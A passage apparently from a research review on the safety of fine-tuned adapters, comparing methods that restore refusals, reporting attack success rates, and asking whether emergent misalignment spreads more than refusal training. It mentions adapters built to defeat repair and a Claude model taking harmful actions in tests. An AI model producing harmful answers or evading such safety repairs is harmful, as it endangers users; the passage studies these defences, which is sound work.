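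The repair worked less well on adapters from outside the project. In 14 adapters that the developers downloaded from a public hub, the rate of coherent harmful answers fell from 49% to 35%, and two of the adapters got slightly worse. An automated attack that kept rewording its requests still succeeded 28% of the time. The method offers no protection against a publisher who designs an adapter to defeat it.

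Another limit is that the developers used base models that had never learned to refuse, so the translator adds refusals the adapter could have had instead of restoring ones the model lost. A chat model would need its own translator, trained on new pairs. Like LoRA-Patch, the translator might undo exceptions that a value module is meant to make.

The weight changes that made adapters safe were almost unrelated between fields, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. The developers argue that no single fixed correction to the weights can repair every adapter. Yet Chhabra and colleagues repaired their five specialist models using one direction, the refusal direction of the original chat model. They edited the weights so that harmful inputs push the activations along it. Harmful answers in the models' own fields fell to 5–12%, and refusals of ordinary instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage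 points.

Both results can be true, because different changes to the weights can move the activations in the same direction. The first method needs an already trained translator and the second needs an aligned version of the same model, so the choice between them depends on which the operator has.

A developer who trains the adapter can try to prevent the damage instead. *RefusalGuard* constrains training so that the model's internal representation of refusal stays in place. It preserved refusals much better than ordinary adapter training, with a small loss of skill in the adapter's domain. But such constraints don't always work. SaLoRA steers an adapter's changes away from the weights that matter for safety, yet attack success in the tests in *You Snooze, You Lose* was 54% with or without it.

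Mixing safety examples into the training data worked best there, with an attack success rate of 2%. A developer who has both kinds of data has little reason to use a more complex method. Given the results on conditional misalignment, though, it may still be worth testing the adapter with prompts from its own field.

### Do harmful traits spread more readily than refusals?

Some evidence suggests that training a module for one domain changes behaviour elsewhere. Training a model on bad advice in one field affected about three in ten of its answers outside that field. But teaching Qwen to refuse requests disguised in one way often did not make it better at refusing requests disguised in other ways. Showing Claude the right action in thousands of situations similar to those it was tested on removed only a third of its harmful actions.

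Other evidence points the opposite way. Training on advice about ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated those same harmful actions, and training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed most emergent misalignment. The reversal may have been easy because the model was returning to behaviour it had already learned rather than learning to refuse for the first time.

The studies differ too much to settle the question. Those on emergent misalignment start with a well-behaved model and count bad answers to open questions. Those on refusals often start with requests the model already answers and count how many it declines. A fairer comparison would use the same model, the same fields and the same number of examples for both, and measure

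spread = (change outside the field) / (change inside the field)

In an invented example, harmful training raises the rate of bad answers from 0% to 90% in medicine and from 0% to 27% elsewhere. The spread, which is the rise elsewhere divided by the rise in medicine, is 0.3. Refusal training raises the refusal rate from 10% to 90% in medicine and from 10% to 50% elsewhere, so its spread is 0.5. The refusals spread more, even though 27% bad answers might look more alarming.

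The test would need a model that hasn't already learned to refuse inside or outside the training domain, and a harmless training set to show how much any fine-tuning changes the scores. It would also have to include prompts from outside the domain that contain a cue from the training data, since a trait can seem confined to its domain only because the other prompts lacked that cue.
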